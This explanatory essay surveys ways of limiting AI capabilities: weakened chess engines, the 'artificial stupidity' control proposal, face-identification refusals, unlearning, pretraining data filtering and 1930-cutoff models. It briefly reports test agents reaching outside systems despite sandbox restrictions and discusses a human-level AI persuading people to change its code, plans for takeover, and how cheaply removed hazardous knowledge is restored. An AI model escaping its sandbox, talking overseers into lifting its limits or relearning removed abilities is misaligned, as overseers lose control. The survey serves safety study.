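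That player can instead set Stockfish to a lower rating. According to a developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, the engine converts the rating into a skill level, and a lower level makes its choice of move more random. The conversion is based on games in which each player has one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, so it is less reliable at other speeds. Changing the setting back immediately restores the engine's full strength.

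However, an engine weakened to a human's strength does not necessarily play like a human. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) tested how often weakened versions of Stockfish chose the move a human had made in the same position. The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. These versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and all of them matched strong club players better than weak ones. The strongest version was generally the best even at predicting weak players' moves.

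Maia is a neural network that learns to predict the chess moves humans play rather than the best moves. Each of its nine versions learned from 12 million online games between players in one rating band. At their best, a selection of these versions predicted between 50.8% and 52.9% of moves correctly, and each version did best on players rated close to those in its training games. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

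Human mistakes also depend on circumstances that a rating doesn't measure, such as time pressure. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-3, a newer predictor trained on fast games but without the moves people made under time pressure. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reports that a model with information about the players' clocks predicted 1.34 percentage points more moves correctly than Maia-3, and 4.92 points more when a player was almost out of time. Part of the 4.92-point gap comes from Maia-3's training, but the model with clock information lost most of its advantage when the researchers scrambled that information.

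The original Maia never learned to play chess at a superhuman level, so it has no hidden superhuman ability. Maia-2 is a less clear case. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how one set of weights imitates eleven levels of skill, from below 1100 to at least 2000. The user supplies a rating, and the network converts it into a vector that changes how it processes the board. The weights that let Maia-2 play like a strong club player are still there when it plays like a beginner.

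### Artificial stupidity as a safety measure

Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose making a general system safer by deliberately limiting its abilities. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task if its developers have limited it to match human ability at that task. They want a system that is generally intelligent but no more capable than an average person, so that it is easier to control.

They start with limiting storage. At one bit per synapse, they put the brain's capacity at no more than $10^{15}$ bits, and they estimate that this much disk space cost about $50,000 in 2017. They seem to have used a price per gigabyte as a price per gigabit, and the true cost was closer to $6,250. Matching the brain's storage would be cheap at either price, so they recommend giving the system far less. They consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe because the system could then keep a copy of Wikipedia, whose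 compressed English text took up about 12 gigabytes.

They also suggest, citing Turing, that $10^7$ bits, little more than a megabyte, might be enough for general intelligence. But Turing gave that figure as the storage capacity engineers could build in 1950. He estimated that the imitation game would need up to $10^9$ bits, a hundred times as much.

For memory access, they borrow a model of human calculation with two tapes, one for long-term and one for short-term memory. The short-term tape would hold only two or three pointers to items on the long-term tape. Writing to long-term memory would be slow. Reading from it would be fast, but still slower than in people. They admit that nobody has a clear estimate of how quickly the brain retrieves information.

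They would also slow down processing. The system would wait before responding to a complex image, which takes the brain up to 100 milliseconds, and would take longer over harder choices. Hick's law, a finding from psychology, gives the time to choose among $n$ equally likely options as

$$T = a + b \log_2 n$$

Here $a$ is a fixed delay and $b$ is the extra time for each bit of uncertainty. If $a$ is 0.1 seconds and $b$ is 0.2 (an invented figure), choosing among four options takes 0.5 seconds and choosing among 32 takes 1.1.

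Lowering the chip's clock speed to match the speed of neurons would be less useful, because the brain does far more work in parallel. Capping operations per second would not be enough either, since an AI might use more efficient methods than the brain.

To stop the system from escaping these limits, developers would forbid it to rewrite its own code and might also encrypt the code. They would also keep records of its activity that it could not erase. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that a system of human intelligence could not persuade people to change the code for it. This is too optimistic, because fraudsters have only human intelligence and regularly persuade people to break rules.

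The last part of the proposal is a list of fourteen human biases to build in:

| Bias | Intended effect on the system |
|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | it fails if it plans a takeover |
| Bandwagon effect | it adopts the values of the group around it |
| Confirmation bias | it keeps finding reasons to help people and value safety |
| Conservatism | it keeps its original values |
| Courtesy bias | it tries not to offend anyone |
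| Functional fixedness | it uses objects only as people normally do |
| Information bias | it gathers more information and thinks for longer |
| Mere-exposure effect | it comes to like people because it is often among them |
| Omission bias | it rates harmful actions far below doing nothing |
| Status quo bias | it prefers actions that leave things as they are |
| Authority bias | it prefers conventional views to extreme ones |
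| System justification | it defends human values and avoids revolution |
| Processing difficulty effect | it prefers well-argued ideas to simple, harmful ones |
| Spotlight effect | it overestimates how many people are watching |

Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit four limitations. The design assumes that the first AGI will be a set of neural networks that emulate the human brain. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may conflict with corrigibility, a system's openness to correction by people. A system under such heavy limits may not be generally intelligent at all. The design also could not produce a safe superintelligence, because it depends on keeping the system at or below human level.

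In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) later presented artificial stupidity as one of two approaches to AI safety. The other, which they call eternal creativity, shares many of its short-term measures but differs on long-term solutions.

### Would the limits work?

The storage limit would remove the wrong abilities first. Ten gigabytes can hold about five billion 16-bit weights. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion, so it would need 80 times the space. DeepMind's grandmaster-level chess network, with 270 million weights, would take up about half a gigabyte, and an exact calculator needs a few thousand bytes. The system could therefore lose most of its general knowledge and still have room for superhuman arithmetic. Better compression would change these figures, but a calculator would always be far smaller than a general model.

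Limiting the system's own arithmetic also achieves little if the system can write and run programs, because exact multiplication takes only a few lines of code. Defenders of the proposal can reply that the limit should apply to the whole system, which would then have no calculator, no internet connection and nowhere to run code. It could still do long multiplication in a chain of thought, but a person with pencil and paper can do roughly the same, and the aim is to match a person. This would probably work, but the system would lose most of its usefulness for programming, engineering or accounting.

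Slower hardware does not make a system's thinking worse. Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge this, noting that an AI could run at human speed and still think far better than people. If a chess engine finds a winning move in one second, the same engine running a thousand times slower finds it in about 17 minutes. It would win just as easily in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move.

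The slower system would be easier to supervise, though. A plan that takes a fast system an hour would take a system running a thousand times slower about six weeks, so people would have time to notice it and step in. This works only if the number of copies is also limited, since a thousand slow copies can do as much as one fast system when the work divides into separate parts.

Competition is a harder problem, because customers would prefer a rival's system that still has the ability, just as they would prefer one without an accidental flaw. Games are an exception, because customers are paying for the weakness. Regulation is the best answer elsewhere. Lorries in the European Union have speed limiters because the law requires them, though some hauliers would prefer faster lorries. A limit on AI would be harder to enforce, because a company could run an unrestricted copy of its model on private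 computers, whereas inspectors can test a lorry at the roadside.

The biases could do harm because they apply to good actions as well as bad ones. A hospital monitor with a strong status quo bias might fail to raise the alarm when a patient gets worse. Functional fixedness could stop a system from suggesting a belt as a tourniquet, and a system with an authority bias would be dangerous under a cruel government. Confirmation bias might lead a system to ignore evidence that its help was hurting someone. Two of the suggested safeguards also conflict. The spotlight effect is meant to make the system overestimate how closely people are watching, while another safeguard is to keep it from knowing that anyone is watching.

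Trazzi and Yampolskiy say developers should add biases with caution. A narrow bias could be useful, such as a preference for inaction only when an action is hard to undo, like deleting a company's records. But that is better described as a safety rule than a human bias, and developers can write it without imitating human irrationality.

### Models that decline to name faces

Developers of general models have already tried to suppress the ability to name people from their faces. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to refuse to identify people in photographs. The model's 2023 system card describes tests with photographs of celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI employees. It reports that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people and that its accuracy at identification fell to 0%.

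OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they don't show how well the rule held against users who tried to get around it. When the model fails to refuse, a wrong answer can also do harm. If a model refuses 98% of a million requests and names the wrong person in the rest, it makes 20,000 false identifications.

Anthropic used a written instruction as well as training. The standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Anthropic's own apps, which the company published in 2024, required the model to respond as if it were "completely face blind". Claude was not to name anyone from their face, imply that it recognised them or mention details it could know only by recognising them. If the user supplied a name, Claude could talk about that person without confirming that the photograph showed them.

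OpenAI's refusals block use of the ability, while Anthropic instructs the model to hide whatever ability it has. Neither measure shows that the ability has been removed from the weights.

More recent rules also restrict what users and companies do. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers from using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build such databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

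Such rules matter because a model's refusal limits only one part of a larger system. In I-XRAY, a separate search engine matched the faces, so a model that never names anyone from a photograph could still fill the language model's role in that system.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning tries to change the weights themselves. Developers choose some material for the model to forget and some for it to keep, then train it further with both in mind. One method, called RMU, was introduced by Li, Pan and colleagues in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It adjusts the weights to reduce

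$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(x_f)$ is the network's internal signal for a text it should forget, and $u$ is a random direction scaled by $c$. The first term therefore replaces that signal with a meaningless one. The second penalises any difference between the signal for an ordinary text, $h(x_r)$, and the original model's signal for the same text, $h_0(x_r)$. A larger $\alpha$ better protects the model's other abilities but makes forgetting harder.

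Li and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological weapons from Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Its score on multiple-choice questions about the subject fell from 63.7% to 31.2%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about 84% of its advantage over guessing. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

The broad average hides some of the damage, because the model did noticeably worse on ordinary questions about virology, which is close to the target. A hospital that wanted a medical assistant would care much more about this loss than about the one-point drop in the average.

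A low score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, and researchers have repeatedly restored abilities that unlearning appeared to have removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues found the same problem even with an idealised method, in which they trained a model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material. The trained model learned to behave like the one it imitated, but it kept the unwanted ability in latent form.

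They had more success when they used the unlearned model to teach a new network with random weights. The new network learned the behaviour it was shown but not the underlying ability. Another version needs less compute because it starts from a partly scrambled copy of the old model. At its strongest setting, the removed ability was as hard to restore as in a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted material, and the process took 60% to 80% as much compute. One test removed multiplication and division from small models while keeping addition and subtraction. This suggests that some arithmetic skills can be separated in small models, but doing so durably takes more than half the compute of retraining from scratch.

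Developers can also prepare for removal during the original training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia so that text about biology changed only a reserved group of weights, which they then deleted. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after RMU. Mistakes in labelling the biology text harmed this method less than they harmed data filtering. But developers have to choose what to remove before they train the model, and these experiments don't show how well the method would work on the largest models.

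### Which abilities come away cleanly?

Inherited abilities are easiest to remove when they come from a tool or module. Disconnecting a calculator or chess engine, or taking out a built-in module such as OccamLLM's calculator, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The removal only works if the system cannot fetch or write a replacement.

Chess is probably one of the easier abilities to separate from the others in a model's weights, because few other tasks depend on it. A model that lost its knowledge of how knights move could still translate a contract. Most users would never notice the loss, though the model might have trouble with chess problems in a mathematics book or with a novel about a chess player.

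Naming faces is harder to separate from the rest of vision, because a model needs much of the same information to describe a face, read an expression or follow one character through a film. The link between a face and a name is more specific, so developers could try to remove only that link. However, a model that cannot name anyone may still be able to tell that two photographs show the same person, as a face matcher does.

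Arithmetic is more closely tied to other skills. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same feature to add 6 and 9 and to predict a journal's publication year. Deleting that feature to weaken the model's addition would also damage its predictions of dates, and perhaps its handling of prices, schedules and recipes.

Programming is a harder case still, because a model can use it to replace other abilities that developers have removed. A model that can no longer multiply can write a program to do it, and one that can no longer play chess can write a program that searches for moves. Preventing this by unlearning would mean also removing the model's programming skill, which is one of the main reasons people pay for general models. Developers who want to keep that skill have to control where the model's programs can run and what they can access.

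## Can a general system be isolated from data?

A face matcher without a gallery keeps all its skill but has almost no information about anyone. Given two photographs of the same person, it can report that they match, but it can't name the person because nothing in it links the face to a name.

The matcher can still do a lot. Given 500 clear photographs from street cameras, it can compare all 124,750 possible pairs and group the photographs by person. At a false-match rate of one in a million, the expected number of false matches is only about 0.12. If the photographs show times and places, each group traces one stranger's movements. A single captioned photograph of that person, such as a picture from a staff web page, then identifies them in every photograph in the group.

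### Where data enter

A general system has more places than a face matcher where such a caption could get in:

| Where data enter | How a stranger's name could get in | How to close the route |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | captioned photographs leave a link between face and name in the weights | remove the photographs or captions before training |
| Saved memory | a note from an earlier session records the name | erase notes after each session |
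| Retrieval and the network | a face search engine or staff database returns the name | disconnect the system |
| The user | someone uploads a photograph with a caption | restrict what users can supply |

Closing one route leaves the others open. A developer could remove every captioned photograph from the training data and then connect the model to a face search engine. Disconnecting the search engine would not erase the names of film stars from the weights. Data can also move between routes. A name a user types may go into the system's saved notes and, if the developer trains on conversations, into the next model's weights.

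Telling a model to ignore information does not close any of the routes. Researchers who test forecasting, for example, want a model to predict a past event as if it did not know the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding that such instructions leave a 52% performance gap between pretended and true ignorance. In *TEMPO*, Zhang (2026) trained two models to use only evidence from before a given date. This reduced leaks of later information from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%, but the information was still in the weights.

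### Stunting and limited services

Bostrom discusses withholding information in *Superintelligence* as a form of stunting, his term for limiting a system's abilities or the information it can get. A summary from IEET, a technology think tank, lists stunting as one of four ways to control what an AI can do, along with boxing (confining the system), incentives and tripwires (tests for signs of danger). Trazzi and Yampolskiy's storage limit is also a kind of stunting.

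Bostrom raises two objections to his own suggestion, according to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. One is that a strong AI may infer much from little information. Even without any documents about people, it might learn something about its programmers by studying its own code. The other is that developers may struggle to limit a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful. A system that knows nothing about disease is unlikely to find a cure for one. The objections are harder to answer together, because withholding more information to prevent inference also makes the system less useful.

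In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposes a different design, in which a collection of AI services could provide general intelligence without one all-purpose agent. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the idea, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task using bounded resources in bounded time. Each service then needs only the information for its own task. A translation service needs the document and a good knowledge of two languages, but not the sender's address book. A passport gate needs the traveller's face and passport photograph, but not a gallery of other people's faces.

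This makes it easier to choose the right amount of information, at least for well-defined tasks. The choice is harder for a task such as diagnosing an unusual illness, where the patient's job or a recent holiday could matter. Services can also reveal more together than alone. The students' I-XRAY system, for example, combined services that each did a limited job. The limits therefore have to cover what information services pass to one another and who can combine their results.

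### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes chosen material before training, so the model never learns from it. Some developers already filter out personal information. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of some categories of personal data and of duplicate text, which models are more likely to memorise.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of filtering as a safety measure, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, and about 91% of the documents passed at this stage. A small neural network could then classify the rest as documents to keep or remove. The strongest version of the filter skipped this second check and removed every document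 with two or more blocked terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions that Li and colleagues had used for unlearning. These questions are partly guessable, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter sets. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer. On the second set, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall overall.

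Filtering was also harder to undo than earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models still resisted relearning it. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

But the filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. They did well on an "open-book" test of 1,000 questions, in which each prompt included the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles a model's internal signals for unwanted material, stopped the models from using the supplied information. No combination of safeguards withstood both extra training and open-book prompts.

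O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give the model a search tool could also use it themselves, so the model may add little. This is a fair point when the information is on a single page, but it is weaker when the job requires reading thousands of pages, because the model's speed could then make a large difference.

### Does filtering still work in larger models?

The main follow-up studies of 2026 used models with up to 7 billion weights. They show how the effects of filtering change as small models get larger, but not how filtering works in the largest commercial models.

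Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights by filtering individual tokens as well as whole documents. If an article about growing vegetables indoors mentions food poisoning once, a document filter must remove the whole article or keep the medical sentence. A token filter can hide just that sentence. With the most effective token filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th.

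Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found it when they removed viral proteins from the training data of narrow systems that model protein sequences. As these systems grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and 99% as much for other proteins. Larger models make better use of their data, so they lose more when developers withhold some of it.

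However, the missing knowledge is cheap to restore. Maiwald and colleagues needed only $47 to $79 of computing to make their largest filtered system match the unfiltered one at modelling viral sequences. They estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Finding that text may be the main obstacle, since the biology, chemistry and computer security data and questions for Li and colleagues' benchmark cost over $200,000 to make.

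A filtered model can regain some skills from very little text. *DETER* (2026) reports that its largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles after 100,000 tokens of extra training, about the length of a novel. Suppressing medical knowledge throughout training raised the amount needed to 2.09 million tokens. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that even if a filter catches every harmful document, harmless data can leave a model well prepared to learn the missing subject later.

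Studies differ on whether larger models are harder to restore. As model size increased, the share of the original training data needed to restore a model fell in Rathi and Radford's experiments but rose in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments. These shares aren't directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

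### Learning from what remains

The experiments of Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, bear directly on Bostrom's worry about inference. They withheld examples of particular skills and measured how much the models learned from everything else. For escaping check in chess, they found that the result depended on the share $f$ of examples kept:

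$$O(f) = f\,O(1) + (1-f)\,O(0)$$

Here $O(f)$ is the odds that a model trained on a fraction $f$ of the examples gives to a legal escape, so $O(1)$ is for a model trained on all of them and $O(0)$ is for one trained on none. The models are assumed to be equally good at predicting everything else. Suppose the fully trained model gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, and the untrained one gives 1 to 1, or 50%. A model trained on a tenth of the examples then gives odds of $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$, or about 64%. So a filter that misses a tenth of the material would leave a noticeable part of the skill, and a perfect filter would still leave whatever the model can learn from other material.

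Chess networks learned a lot about answering check from games that contained none. Marosi and Antal trained some networks only on games in which nobody ever gave check. At the first check in a new game, these networks ranked the player's actual move above every other legal reply in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for networks with full training. Games without check still contain indirect evidence about it, because players never move their king to a square that an enemy piece attacks. However, a network that had never trained on replies to check put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check.

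Language models can also infer facts from scattered clues. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. Such inferences were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns. Models can also learn from a few stray examples. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents.

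These results support Bostrom's objection more for rules and patterns than for isolated facts. A model can work out a rule of chess from many games, but it can hardly work out a drug's dose from cookery books. This may explain why Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored close to chance in medical exams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A stranger's name is a very isolated fact, because a face gives almost no clue to it. Filtering should therefore work well to stop a model from naming strangers, as long as the model can't get the name another way.

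A model that learns part of a skill indirectly can also acquire the rest more quickly. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the material on the programming language Rust from the training data of a model with 7 billion weights. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, while an unfiltered model reached 76%. After they restored the normal mix of data, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

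Filtering still has an advantage over unlearning. In the chess experiments, networks that had never trained on a skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as networks that had learned the skill and then lost it.

### Models that stop at 1930

A historical cutoff is an extreme form of data filtering. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), similar projects include Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and TypewriterLM, whose training text stops before 1913.

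Talkie's answers describe a second world war as doubtful and 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Yet Levine and colleagues found that the model also had some information about that war, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could list laws that President Roosevelt signed in the 1930s.

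Later facts get into the training data because some documents are misdated and old books have modern introductions and footnotes. Scanning can also add modern text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still wrote "Digitized by Google". Ordinary text-recognition software makes so many mistakes that models learn only 30% as efficiently from its output as from human transcriptions. Newer AI systems read the pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

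Teaching a model to hold a conversation can also expose it to modern material. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore applies the date cutoff to the example conversations as well as the main training text. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, then used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. One version began to answer in numbered lists like those on modern websites.

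To find out how the missing data affected Talkie, Levine and colleagues trained a model of the same design on modern web text with the same amount of computing. Talkie did about as well as the modern model on basic language and number tasks but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. The remaining gap may come from poor scans and a different mix of subjects, so it does not measure the effect of the cutoff alone.

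The researchers also tested whether models with this cutoff could write Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They put several example programs in the prompt and allowed 100 attempts per problem. The models solved a few simple problems, far fewer than models trained on the web. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward by five, talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. A model can therefore apply general skills to a subject absent from its training data, but so far only in a very limited way, and only because the prompt included examples.

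### Keeping the reasoning and dropping the facts

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has proposed removing most stored facts from models and keeping what he calls the "cognitive core". In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that models might do better on unfamiliar problems if they had less knowledge to fall back on. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his description of such a model, which would have a few billion weights and sacrifice as much encyclopaedic knowledge as possible for capability.

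Removing facts cleanly may be difficult. Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) argue in *Digital Metabolism* that current models hold reasoning and facts in the same weights. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, offers some evidence that researchers can partly separate the two. Goodfire removed directions in the weights that mainly support memorised text, while largely preserving reasoning. According to Dataconomy, mathematical performance fell to 66%, while logic tasks were almost unaffected. The drop in mathematical performance fits the finding that models do arithmetic partly with memorised tables.

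Another approach is to keep facts outside the model from the start. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) proposes a reasoning module that reads from and writes to a separate memory. This would make isolation easier, because an operator can disconnect a database much more easily than remove facts from weights. But the model would still need enough built-in knowledge to form useful queries, since it is unlikely to search for a disease if its training never covered it.

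### Disconnecting the network

Operators can run a system on a computer with no network connection. More often, they use a sandbox, a restricted environment that allows some programs and connections and blocks others. In 2026, agents being tested reached outside systems despite such restrictions, as OpenAI described in its August report on the Hugging Face incident.

Fully disconnecting a system is more secure than sandboxing it, but does not change what is already in the weights. People also have to bring questions in and take answers out. If the system needs a company's accounts to do its job, somebody has to copy them onto the computer, and the system then has that data even without a network.

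### What isolation costs

An isolated system's knowledge goes out of date. If 5% of the facts it needs changed every year, and each was equally likely to change, about 90% of its facts would still be right after two years without updates, and 77% after five. This hardly matters for a translator of Latin, but it could be dangerous in a system that advises on drug safety.

The system also can't look up a source to check its answers, and it may not recognise what it doesn't know. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models about health, some answers were mostly fluent but false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Refusals can reduce this problem. The model with the strictest token filter refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model after both were trained to decline them.

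Filters also remove harmless material. In the last stage of training, the blocklist alone in *Deep Ignorance* removed 9.36% of documents, but adding the neural network's check reduced this to 4.96%. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such losses could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. A government could use the same method to keep political facts or opinions out of a model, as *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues.

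Developers can reduce the loss of usefulness by giving different users different access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without the sensitive material and connecting it to a database of that material only for trusted users. Roland and colleagues instead store each sensitive subject in a small removable module of the network. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module but changes the shared weights only some of the time. The operator can then switch that module on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everyone else. In their tests, one such model behaved much like five separately filtered models and cost a fifth as much to train. Both designs depend on the operator correctly deciding whom to trust and keeping the module or database away from everyone else.
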